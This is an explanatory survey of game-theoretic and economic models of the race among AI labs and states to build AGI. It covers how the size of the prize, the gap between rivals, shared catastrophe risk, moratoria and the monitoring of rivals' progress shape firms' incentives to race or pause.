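Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a threshold, the critical market size. Above that threshold, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

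Suppose achieving AGI safely is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain 9.5 from success and lose 5 from catastrophe, for an expected value of 4.5. At 20 percent, it can expect to gain 8 and lose 20, for an expected value of −12. The expected value is zero at about 9.1 percent. If adding firms gradually raises the risk, the critical number of firms is the number at which the risk passes 9.1 percent.

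If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a firm with no rivals would stop. But if a rival is going to achieve AGI anyway, the firm's expected loss is 20 if it stays out and only 12 if it wins. The firm is better off racing, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris, because a catastrophe would affect it either way.

Winning (−12) is better than losing (−20) by 8, the expected gain from success. The size of the loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect this difference, which would still be 8 if the loss were 1,000 instead of 100. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about waiting, which doesn't protect a firm if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first. A firm that believes it is more careful than its rivals has an even stronger reason to race, because it expects its own victory to make a catastrophe less likely.

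This may explain how the head of an AI lab can sincerely warn about catastrophe while spending billions of dollars on the technology. It may also explain why some labs ask for regulation, since a rule that slowed everyone would free each lab from the need to match the others. However, the argument holds only if each lab believes it can't stop the others by staying out, and a lab that wanted to race for other reasons could say the same.

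In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. One interpretation is that in races with fewer firms, each has a valuable prize and uses some of the extra resources to protect it. In races with more firms, they value winning mainly because losing would be worse, which gives them more reason to spend on speed.

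A government that restricted access to computing could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few firms were racing, even though AGI would arrive later. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and giving the remaining ones enough support to work on both speed and safety. Acting on this would be hard without knowing which side of the cutoff today's labs are on. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the labs disagree about.

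In the model, a single firm can also improve the race by committing to a slower and safer approach, which leads its rivals to slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have the same effect. In both cases the rivals have to believe the commitment, and a company whose investors expect it to win would struggle to persuade them.

### When a pause is in both sides' interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would serve a country's own interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state more likely to lose.

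A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The prize is therefore the winner's advantage W, which runs from 0, when it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. C can be larger than 1, so a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from a safe victory. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't allow this, because it sets the value of a disaster at 0.

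If both states make the same choice, their chances of winning follow the logit contest from the previous section, with contest sensitivity replaced by 1/σ, where σ is the level of technological uncertainty. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state effectively adds 0.15 to its position.

A state's best response depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If its rival pauses, it should pause when

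C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 (not enmity), p is the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is 0.15/σ. If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − p) − 1.

When W = 1, σ = 0.1 and neither state leads, each prefers to pause if its rival also pauses and C is at least 1.6. If C is at least 8.9, each prefers to pause even if its rival races. The table compares this with a race in which one state leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice.

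| Cost of catastrophe (C) | States level | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Only the follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race | Only the follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome "Preemption" when both states must race and "Safe Harmony" when both must pause. When both outcomes are stable, they call the situation "Trust", because each state will pause only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

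In this model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The follower becomes less willing to pause, because racing greatly improves its small chance of winning, and it risks causing a catastrophe only if it wins. In the contests of the previous section, a distant follower often gave up to save money. Here racing costs no money, so a distant follower keeps going and takes more risks.

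A gap between states can also solve the problem of trust. If C is 5, two evenly matched states may both race because each fears that the other will. But when one is clearly ahead, it pauses no matter what its rival does, so the follower prefers to pause too.

A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier at any gap. Halving the prize, W, lowers the two thresholds for level states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.3 and 3.9. Greater uncertainty, σ, also makes a moratorium easier. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the original thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because a small advantage in speed is less likely to decide the race. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formula one side always wins, so the result actually shows what happens when being ahead matters less.

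For the same reason, when both states agree to a moratorium in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk of catastrophe. That assumption may make pausing look more attractive than it is. If a pause lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 5 percent, the threshold at which evenly matched states would pause together would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

Labs could plausibly take the place of the states, but C might then be lower. A government may value its country's survival at many times the benefit of winning. A company's shareholders can lose at most their investment if the disaster leaves them alive, so they might accept a risk that their government wouldn't.

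### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They think advocates of an AGI race see the world this way, and argue that the advocates are wrong. RAND, an American research organization, sees the incentives more as the advocates do. Its model of the race between countries suggests that countries will continue to favor faster development.

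The main alternative is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. It is then stable for both sides to hold back or for both to race, as in the Trust region above. For an agreement to work, each side must be confident that the other will comply, but penalties for racing are unnecessary because neither side wants to race alone.

The example with a prize of 10 and a catastrophic loss of 100 can be either game. Suppose two equal firms each decide whether to build AGI, and nothing happens if neither does.

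- If the chance of catastrophe is below 4.8 percent, both firms prefer racing each other to a world in which neither builds AGI, so there is no dilemma.
- Between 4.8 and 9.1 percent, each firm would build whatever the other did, but both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 9.1 percent, a firm would build only if it expected its rival to. This is a stag hunt.

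Achieving AGI stops having positive expected value when the chance of catastrophe reaches 9.1 percent. Firms that race beyond that point are in a stag hunt in which they have failed to coordinate, and they would all stop if each were confident that the others would. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race fits this description on plausible assumptions. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to remove that positive expected value.

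Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom that essay quotes, doubts that an agreement would last. He argues that a few months' delay could leave a country behind permanently, so in a tight race each side would be strongly tempted to break it. His argument applies the central claim about prize and gap to treaties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If it couldn't, breaking an agreement would be less tempting, even in a close race.

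To avoid a race, the two firms also need to agree roughly on the risk. Suppose one firm thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent. The first will build regardless of what its rival does. The second would prefer that neither build, but it will build too if it expects the first to. One optimistic firm is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other is right about the danger.

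Competitors may find it hard to estimate the risk honestly. Polborn recounts that in 1942, scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance were more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn considers such precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the scientists had chosen the wrong model.

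In all these games, each side also chooses before it knows what the other will do. Real labs can slow down for a month, see whether their rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but that a country can influence whether its opponent does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can adjust their speed at every moment, and two firms that are level can both pause as long as they haven't moved too far ahead of safety research.

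## Models in which every lab shares the risk of catastrophe

A lab that speeds up can endanger its rivals as well as itself. Several economic models from 2025 and 2026 combine this shared danger with a contest for a prize. A larger prize then gives each lab more reason to race, but also more to lose in a catastrophe.

### The cost of a month's delay

Gan models three equal labs during the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing, which it chooses at the start, to research that makes its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. A catastrophe caused by any lab's AI destroys all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has an equally valuable business, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much. A logit contest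 decides the winner, so reaching the more advanced AI earlier improves a lab's odds.

Because safety knowledge grows every month, a slower lab knows more about controlling its AI when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra time, so delay reduces the danger.

Suppose one lab considers taking a month longer. It would pay in two ways:

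- Its profits would arrive a month later, which costs 0.25 percent of the lab's expected value at Gan's discount rate.
- Its chance of winning would fall by about 1.7 percentage points. If its business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, the lab's expected value is 2, so it would lose 0.05, or 2.5 percent.

The delay is worthwhile only if it raises the lab's chance of surviving by at least 2.75 percent of its current level. But one lab's delay reduces only the danger from its own AI, which is a third of the total. The lab will therefore accept the month only if the same delay by all three labs would raise the chance of survival by three times as much, or 8.25 percent. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. Its general formula is

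N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the contest sensitivity (0.075 a month) and π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value (half, in this case).

Gan rounds the hurdle to 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because a lab that delays bears the whole cost of later profits but ignores the safety benefit to its two rivals. The contest adds the remaining 7.5 points.

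A rule that slowed every lab equally would not change any lab's chance of winning, and the labs together would take the whole safety benefit into account. They would then accept a month's delay even if it raised the chance of survival by only 0.25 percent.

### Removing the contest or the externality

Gan removed the forces from the model separately and together to see how much each one matters. The table includes the length of the period, and the second row's length comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

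| Forces at work | Hurdle per month | Computing used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is not a complete halt, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, each lab has almost 3,000 times as much as it started with.

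A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and then removing the contest lowers it by another 27 points, or 39 percent of the total reduction. Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent.

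The share of the risk attributed to each force depends on which is added first, because the two multiply each other. Starting from the common rule, the externality alone adds 6 points of risk and the contest alone adds 27. Together they add 69, more than twice the sum. A lab that ignores two thirds of the safety benefit needs that benefit to be three times as large before it will accept a given loss from delay, and the contest makes that loss much larger. The contest accounts for 39 percent of the added risk if it is added first and 91 percent if it is added after the externality, so either figure is misleading unless the order is stated.

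A larger prize and a more decisive lead (a higher κ) also reinforce each other in this model. At baseline, the prize is half of the labs' combined value and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Cutting the prize to a quarter of their combined value lowers that chance to 49 percent, and so does halving κ. Making both changes lowers the hurdle to 2.6 percent, which implies a chance of catastrophe of about 32 percent. From there, restoring either the prize or κ adds about 17 percentage points, and restoring both adds 43. The reinforcement ends once labs can't go any faster. Doubling κ, or raising the prize to three quarters of the labs' value, makes them put all the computing they can spare into research, which gives an 81 percent chance of catastrophe in either case.

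Gan's main results concern labs that are exactly level, but the payoff formula also gives the loss from a month's delay when one lab is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other. The table shows only the loss that comes from the contest, as a percentage of the delaying lab's expected value.

| | Prize worth 3 times the business | Prize worth 6 times the business |
|---|---|---|
| Three level labs | 2.5% | 3.3% |
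| Leader, a year ahead | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Each follower | 2.3% | 3.3% |

For the leader, doubling the prize adds 0.5 points, closing the gap adds 0.4, and doing both adds 1.2. For a follower, closing the gap has almost no effect, and none when the prize is larger. A follower is less likely to win, so its expected value is lower and it loses less in a catastrophe. This makes it relatively willing to gamble even when it is far behind.

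### Publishing everything at once

A common rule needs somebody to enforce it, but Gan finds that instant publication would slow labs to the same pace as the rule would. If every lab publishes each discovery about capabilities immediately, all three work from the same knowledge, and extra research by one lab brings every lab's arrival forward by the same amount. No lab can get ahead, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize whatever it does.

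Sharing knowledge also removes the hazard externality. When labs kept their work private, a lab that sped up received all the benefit of getting its own profits sooner. With shared knowledge, its research speeds up everyone's profits and everyone's danger in the same proportion. The lab therefore compares the full danger with the discount rate, as it would under a common rule.

Real releases are less open than this ideal. A company that publishes a discovery three months late keeps a head start for those three months, which at Gan's contest sensitivity improves its odds against each rival by about 25 percent. Labs also keep some research private, so they can still compete on it. The model leaves out foreign labs, which can read whatever domestic labs publish. Open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, since a developer can release a finished system without explaining how it was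 made. Open publication therefore helps show what drives the race in the model, but partial openness might mainly help followers catch up.

Restraint by one lab reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a rule that binds every lab. If one lab adopts the pace that rule sets, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize and so has more to lose.

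More safety research also reduces the risk less than it might, because labs speed up when speed is less dangerous. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

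### Weak points in the calibration

Gan calibrated the contest's 7.5 points rather than measuring them. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, calculated that this required a hurdle of 8.3 percent, and then chose κ so that the contest accounted for the part of the hurdle that discounting and the externality could not. Anyone who thinks labs race for other reasons, such as a belief that their own AI will be safer, could attribute part of the 7.5 points to those reasons. The method also can't distinguish a large prize in an indecisive contest from a small prize in a decisive one, because only the product of κ and π affects the result.

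The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. When Gan lowered it to 25 percent and refitted the model, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7 percent. The contest then explained 69 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule if Gan removed it first, and 20 percent if he removed it second. The average was 44 percent, so the externality mattered more than the contest.

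The calibration fails if the risk of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the externality alone would then push labs past the assumed research share, even without the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median estimate of this risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff, so the right figure for this model should be higher, but it could easily be much lower than 75 percent.

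The fit also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of κ then makes labs settle on a 50 percent research share. The danger is concentrated in so short a time that a lab that delays spends extra months in a very dangerous state, which cancels much of the benefit of knowing more. Labs can still race in this case. If κ stays at 0.075 and the period lasts nine months, they put everything they can into research. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for part of that range.

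Labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race. Real labs could sell the computing they took away from research, which would make slowing down more attractive, but they would also lose customers to a rival with a better model. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Each lab in the model also commits to one research share for the whole period, so it can't speed up when it sees a rival getting close or slow down when it sees a rival slowing.

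### When firms can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, choosing any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Disaster cannot strike while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, disaster strikes at a certain rate and permanently ends both firms' profits.

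In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when a firm races, its own profits grow at a rate α and its rival's shrink at a smaller rate β. They compare two equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research does. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

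In the simplest version, the disaster rate λ is the same at any distance above the safety level. The possible outcomes are then:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race. Two racing firms' profits grow faster than two pacing firms' profits by exactly this amount, so low danger isn't a good enough reason to hold back.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. This is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races. When the danger is greater, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will.
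- In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The table shows these limits for some invented annual rates.

| | α | β | g | Only racing if λ is below | Only pacing if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
| Capability pays more | 70% | 40% | 0.5 | 15% | 35% |
| Rivals hurt each other more | 60% | 50% | 0.5 | 5% | 30% |
| Safety research is faster | 60% | 40% | 0.75 | 5% | 15% |

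When capability pays more, firms tolerate more danger before they pace. Fiercer rivalry makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because two firms gain less from racing side by side. If both firms' profits were ten times as large at every level of capability, neither limit would change, because the firms would gain ten times as much from racing but also lose ten times as much in a disaster.

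### Why a leader might wait

A leader that waits gives up an advantage, so it needs something in return, which in the pacing equilibrium is a rival that will slow down once the two are level. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety level, the disaster rate above that level is 20 percent a year, and firms discount the future at 40 percent a year. The other numbers are in the first row of the table. A six-month lead is the progress a firm makes in six months at full speed.

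With a six-month lead, waiting is worth 2.8 years of the leader's current profits, and racing is worth 2.5. With a two-year lead, waiting is worth only 2.2, because the leader's profits would shrink for four years while its rival caught up. The leader therefore waits only if its lead is less than about a year. If α is 70 percent instead of 60, that threshold falls to about six months.

This reverses the usual interaction between prize and gap. The leader keeps racing when the advance is valuable and the gap is wide, while a narrow gap makes restraint easier. The reversal applies only at intermediate levels of danger. Above that range, a leader at the safety level waits no matter how far ahead it is.

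A leader that is already above the safety level can pause completely until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both firms pause until safety research does too. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader sometimes races a little further before pausing, to prolong its advantage. When safety research is very far behind, the leader doesn't pause at all, because it would lose too much by waiting and the danger would continue in the meantime.

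Waiting makes sense only if the rival will eventually slow down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that expected it would still choose to race.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In the paper's version, new capabilities stay hidden and earn no revenue until the firm deploys them after a fixed delay. The threat of a later race may not deter a firm that would start it with a lead.

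With the same invented numbers, two evenly matched firms can sustain pacing if the delay in seeing each other's progress is no longer than about two years. When α is 70 percent, so that capability is worth more, the limit falls to about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators, such as those from the research organization METR, inside the firms to reveal progress before deployment. But racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so the evaluators would make restraint possible but not guarantee it.

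### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms instead choose when to stop developing a technology. They advance at the same speed while developing it, and a firm that stops can't start again. Only development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can use what they have built without further risk.

As the technology advances, the danger eventually outweighs what a firm could gain by pulling ahead of a level rival. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and prefer to stop too, so it won't fall behind. The firms either both stop at this point or both stop earlier, at different times.

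In one example, a logit contest determines market shares, and profits depend on those shares. Its sensitivity, γ, plays the same role as κ in Gan's model. The table applies the paper's formulas to a danger that starts at 20 percent a year and grows as the firms advance.

| γ | Where a firm with no real rival would stop | Furthest that two rivals would go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years of progress | 1.0 years of progress |
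| 1 | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.6 years | 4.7 years |

A more decisive contest pushes the furthest stopping point outward. Market size doesn't appear in the formula. In another example, where firms use better technology to lower their costs, a larger market makes them stop earlier. They already earn good profits, so a further improvement adds proportionally less to what they would be risking.

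### Slow detection and distrust

When a firm stops, its rival keeps improving and the danger continues until the rival notices. If detection is slow enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, even though disaster is then certain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this happens when a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, if the example's rates are annual. Rivals in AI would surely notice sooner, but the example assumes a danger so extreme (a 63 percent chance of disaster each year) that firms are very eager to stop. With less danger or more impatient firms, detection would have to be faster to prevent this equilibrium.

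Distrust is a greater obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average detection time of two years, the firms always race forever if each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms might stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and hope that the rival follows, and two willing firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows.

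Faster detection doesn't always help firms that distrust each other. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8.3 percent chance of being willing to stop. If detection takes between about 2.3 and 4 years on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting to check on the rival would take too long. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, checking is quick enough that each firm would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive only when detection takes less than 7 months. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement collapse, but a large one could remove the need to agree on a date.

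These results assume that the danger ends when development ends. If existing AI remained dangerous, stopping would prevent only the danger that further development would add. Firms would then respond to how quickly the danger was growing, so a severe but constant danger wouldn't stop them. Raising the background danger could prolong the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

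### Deploying to avoid coming second

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks when a player would deploy artificial general intelligence that might cause a disaster. Deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability q. The player that deploys second receives a share S of its value, and both lose D if it is unsafe. A player would rather go first than second once the AI is worth more than

I / ((1 − 2S) × q).

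But going first has a positive expected value only once the AI is worth more than

(I + (1 − q) × D) / ((1 − S) × q).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The size of the disaster appears only in the second formula. The following results assume a cost of 10 and an 80 percent chance of safety.

| Second player's share | Loss from a disaster | Value at which players rush to deploy | Value at which deployment is worthwhile |
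|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 100 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

A worse disaster widens the region without delaying deployment. Sharing the prize makes players wait for a more valuable AI, but it eliminates the region only if the second player's share is large enough. In this example, a 25 percent share leaves the region as wide as with no sharing, while a 40 percent share eliminates it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows that when the second player gets nothing, the region exists for any disaster risk above zero.

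The revised version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also gives a formula for the extra benefit of going first when a player trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. This benefit equals D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety). If a player puts those chances at 80 and 70 percent and D is 100, the benefit is 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AI of almost any value.

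Tan's result is more pessimistic than those of Gan or Fudenberg and Koh because Tan assumes that waiting does nothing for safety. In Gan's model, one lab's delay removes part of the danger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, it may persuade the rival to slow down. Tan's assumption is reasonable for the last moments of a race that neither side can stop, but less so for the preceding months or years, when a player still has time to see how its rival responds.

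### How the prize and the gap affect each model

| Model | Larger prize | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Labs go faster if the prize grows relative to the rest of their business | The leader has more reason to hurry; followers' incentives hardly change |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Firms tolerate more danger if capability pays more | At intermediate danger, the leader is more willing to wait |
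| *Racing to Ruin* | A more decisive contest makes firms stop later; a larger market doesn't | Firms go further before stopping |
| Tan | Players deploy at a lower chance of safety | The leader can't afford to wait |

Tan's formulas don't include a gap, so the last entry comes from his discussion of monitoring. A leader that can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy can wait until deployment is worthwhile. As the rival gets closer, either side may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

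In Gan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's, growth that multiplies every lab's profits by the same amount doesn't make labs hurry. It does in the simple contest models, where speed costs a sum of money that stays the same when the prize doubles. In the three shared-risk models, a lab that hurries risks losing its business, and that loss grows with the business. A lab hurries more only if being ahead becomes worth more compared with what it would have anyway. By this reasoning, the trillions of dollars in AI spending and valuations matter less than how well a lab in second place can do. The revenue that OpenAI kept through a weak autumn would be a reason for it to be cautious, as well as a sign of success.

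The models disagree more about the gap between labs. Labs in Gan's model choose their pace in advance, so a close rival can only make each month more valuable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a close rival can also catch up quickly and then slow down alongside the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were too close to rank in September 2026, could be in either situation. The small gap makes them hurry if each expects the other to race, but it makes a joint slowdown easier if each can see what the other is doing and expects it to slow down.

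With more than two labs, a slowdown would soon involve the followers too. If the leading labs halved their pace and Moonshot advanced at the leaders' old pace, its 4.4-month lag would disappear in about nine months. The leaders would then have to judge whether Moonshot was willing to slow down too or was the kind of rival that never stops.

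## Simulating and estimating the interaction

The contest and shared-risk models derive labs' behavior from assumptions about what labs want. A researcher could instead estimate the interaction from data on real labs, or simulate races that are too complicated to solve by hand. Whether an estimate shows any interaction can depend on whether the researcher measures racing pressure in dollars or in percentages.

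### Regression with a product term

A regression finds the equation that best fits a set of observations. To look for an interaction between prize and gap, a researcher would include their product:

pressure = b₀ + b₁ × prize + b₂ × narrow + b₃ × (prize × narrow) + error.

Suppose pressure is the value of being a month faster, and both pressure and the prize are measured in billions of dollars. "Narrow" is 1 if the gap is narrow and 0 if it is wide. An extra $1 billion of prize then adds b₁ to the pressure when the gap is wide and b₁ + b₃ when it is narrow, so b₃ is the interaction coefficient.

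The invented figures in the first section's table fit this equation exactly if b₁ is 0.01, b₃ is 0.04 and the other two coefficients are zero. An extra $1 billion of prize makes a month worth $10 million more when the gap is wide and $50 million more when it is narrow. The zero for b₂ means only that the gap would have no effect if the prize were zero, not that the gap is unimportant.

Now suppose the researcher uses logarithms of the pressure and the prize, which turn multiplication into addition. The same figures then fit

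ln(pressure) = ln(0.01) + ln(prize) + 1.61 × narrow.

The labs behave as before, but the product term disappears when pressure is measured in logarithms instead of dollars. A tenfold increase in the prize multiplies the pressure by ten and narrowing the gap multiplies it by five, each regardless of the other, so the interaction in dollars becomes two separate effects in logarithms.

An interaction can also appear in percentages but not in dollars. In the earlier contest where a lab had a head start worth 10, doubling the prize raised the leader's spending from 15 to 40, compared with 25 to 50 in a level race. Spending rises by 25 in both cases, but the percentage increase is larger when the gap is wide, which is the opposite of the central claim.

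Dollars are the better scale for the claim that labs hurry more, because a lab compares the money it would gain by saving a month with the money it would spend to save it. Some interactions appear on any scale. For example, if a larger prize made labs hurry when the gap was narrow and slow down when it was wide, taking logarithms would not remove the interaction.

A single product term can also miss an interaction, because it only allows the prize's effect to change steadily as the gap widens. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In their model, when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A straight line fitted to that pattern could be flat. Estimating the prize's effect separately for narrow, medium and wide gaps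 would reveal the pattern.

### The data problem

A regression on AI labs would need a monthly measure of each lab's hurry, such as the share of its computing power it uses to make models more capable or the time it spends testing them before release. Outsiders see little of this data. The prize is even harder to measure, because revenue and valuations mostly track the size of the market.

Public benchmarks measure the gap only roughly, and random errors in a measurement usually make its estimated effect look weaker than it is.

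Eight labs observed for three years would provide 288 monthly observations, but these would contain less information than 288 independent ones, because a lab's behavior changes little from one month to the next and the labs react to each other. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect of the prize also takes four times as many observations, if they are spread evenly over the four combinations of prize and gap.

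Many events affect all the labs at once. OpenAI's release of o1 redirected research across the industry, and cheaper chips or a rush of investment can speed everyone up. A researcher can remove such shocks by comparing labs within the same month, although this also removes the average effect of a growing market. The product term can still be estimated, because market growth might speed up labs with close rivals more than others. But AI has been doing more of the research during the same years. If that also made close races more intense, the researcher would wrongly attribute the change to market growth.

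The most serious difficulty is that labs' spending changes their leads. A follower that hurries narrows the gap, so narrow gaps would tend to accompany fast work even if labs ignored their rivals. A leader that hurries widens the gap, which biases the estimate the other way. To separate cause from effect, the researcher needs something that changes the gap for an unrelated reason, much as Aghion and colleagues used privatizations and trade reforms to isolate changes in competition. A construction delay at a rival's data center might work, since it would improve a lab's position without changing the lab's own computing power. This method would require many such delays, and labs would have to learn about them.

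### Simulating players who copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated the AI race in *To regulate or not*, partly because data on it are hard to get. In their model, two players race through W rounds of development for a prize B. A player that skips safety precautions works s times as fast as a safe one, so it needs only W/s rounds. Players that finish together split the prize.

The players also share smaller earnings b in each round, in proportion to their speed. A safe player pays a cost c per round. An unsafe player avoids this cost but earns nothing in a round if someone discovers what it is doing, and it may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. If p is the risk of disaster for a player that never takes precautions, two safe players each earn an average per round of

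B / (2W) + b/2 − c,

while an unsafe player facing a safe one earns

(1 − p) × (sB/W + its share of b).

The table applies the paper's formulas to a prize of 10,000, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, a 60 percent risk of disaster and a 10 percent chance of discovery in each round.

| Rounds (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
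|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 51 | 0.84 | 60.9 | 30.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle race is a stag hunt. In the longest race, safety always pays.

With these numbers, a player facing a safe rival gains 0.1 × B/W − 0.136 per round by dropping its precautions. Doubling the prize adds 10 to this gain in the shortest race but only 0.001 in the longest, so the effect of the prize depends strongly on the length of the race. This differs from the interaction between prize and gap, because the players start level and W measures their distance from the finish. The result supports the idea that labs would cut more corners if they thought a decisive breakthrough was near.

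The 0.1 comes from (1 − p) × s − ½, so it also depends on s, the speed a player gains by being unsafe. If s were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the figure would be −0.02, and a larger prize would make precautions more attractive against a safe rival, because the extra speed would no longer justify risking the prize.

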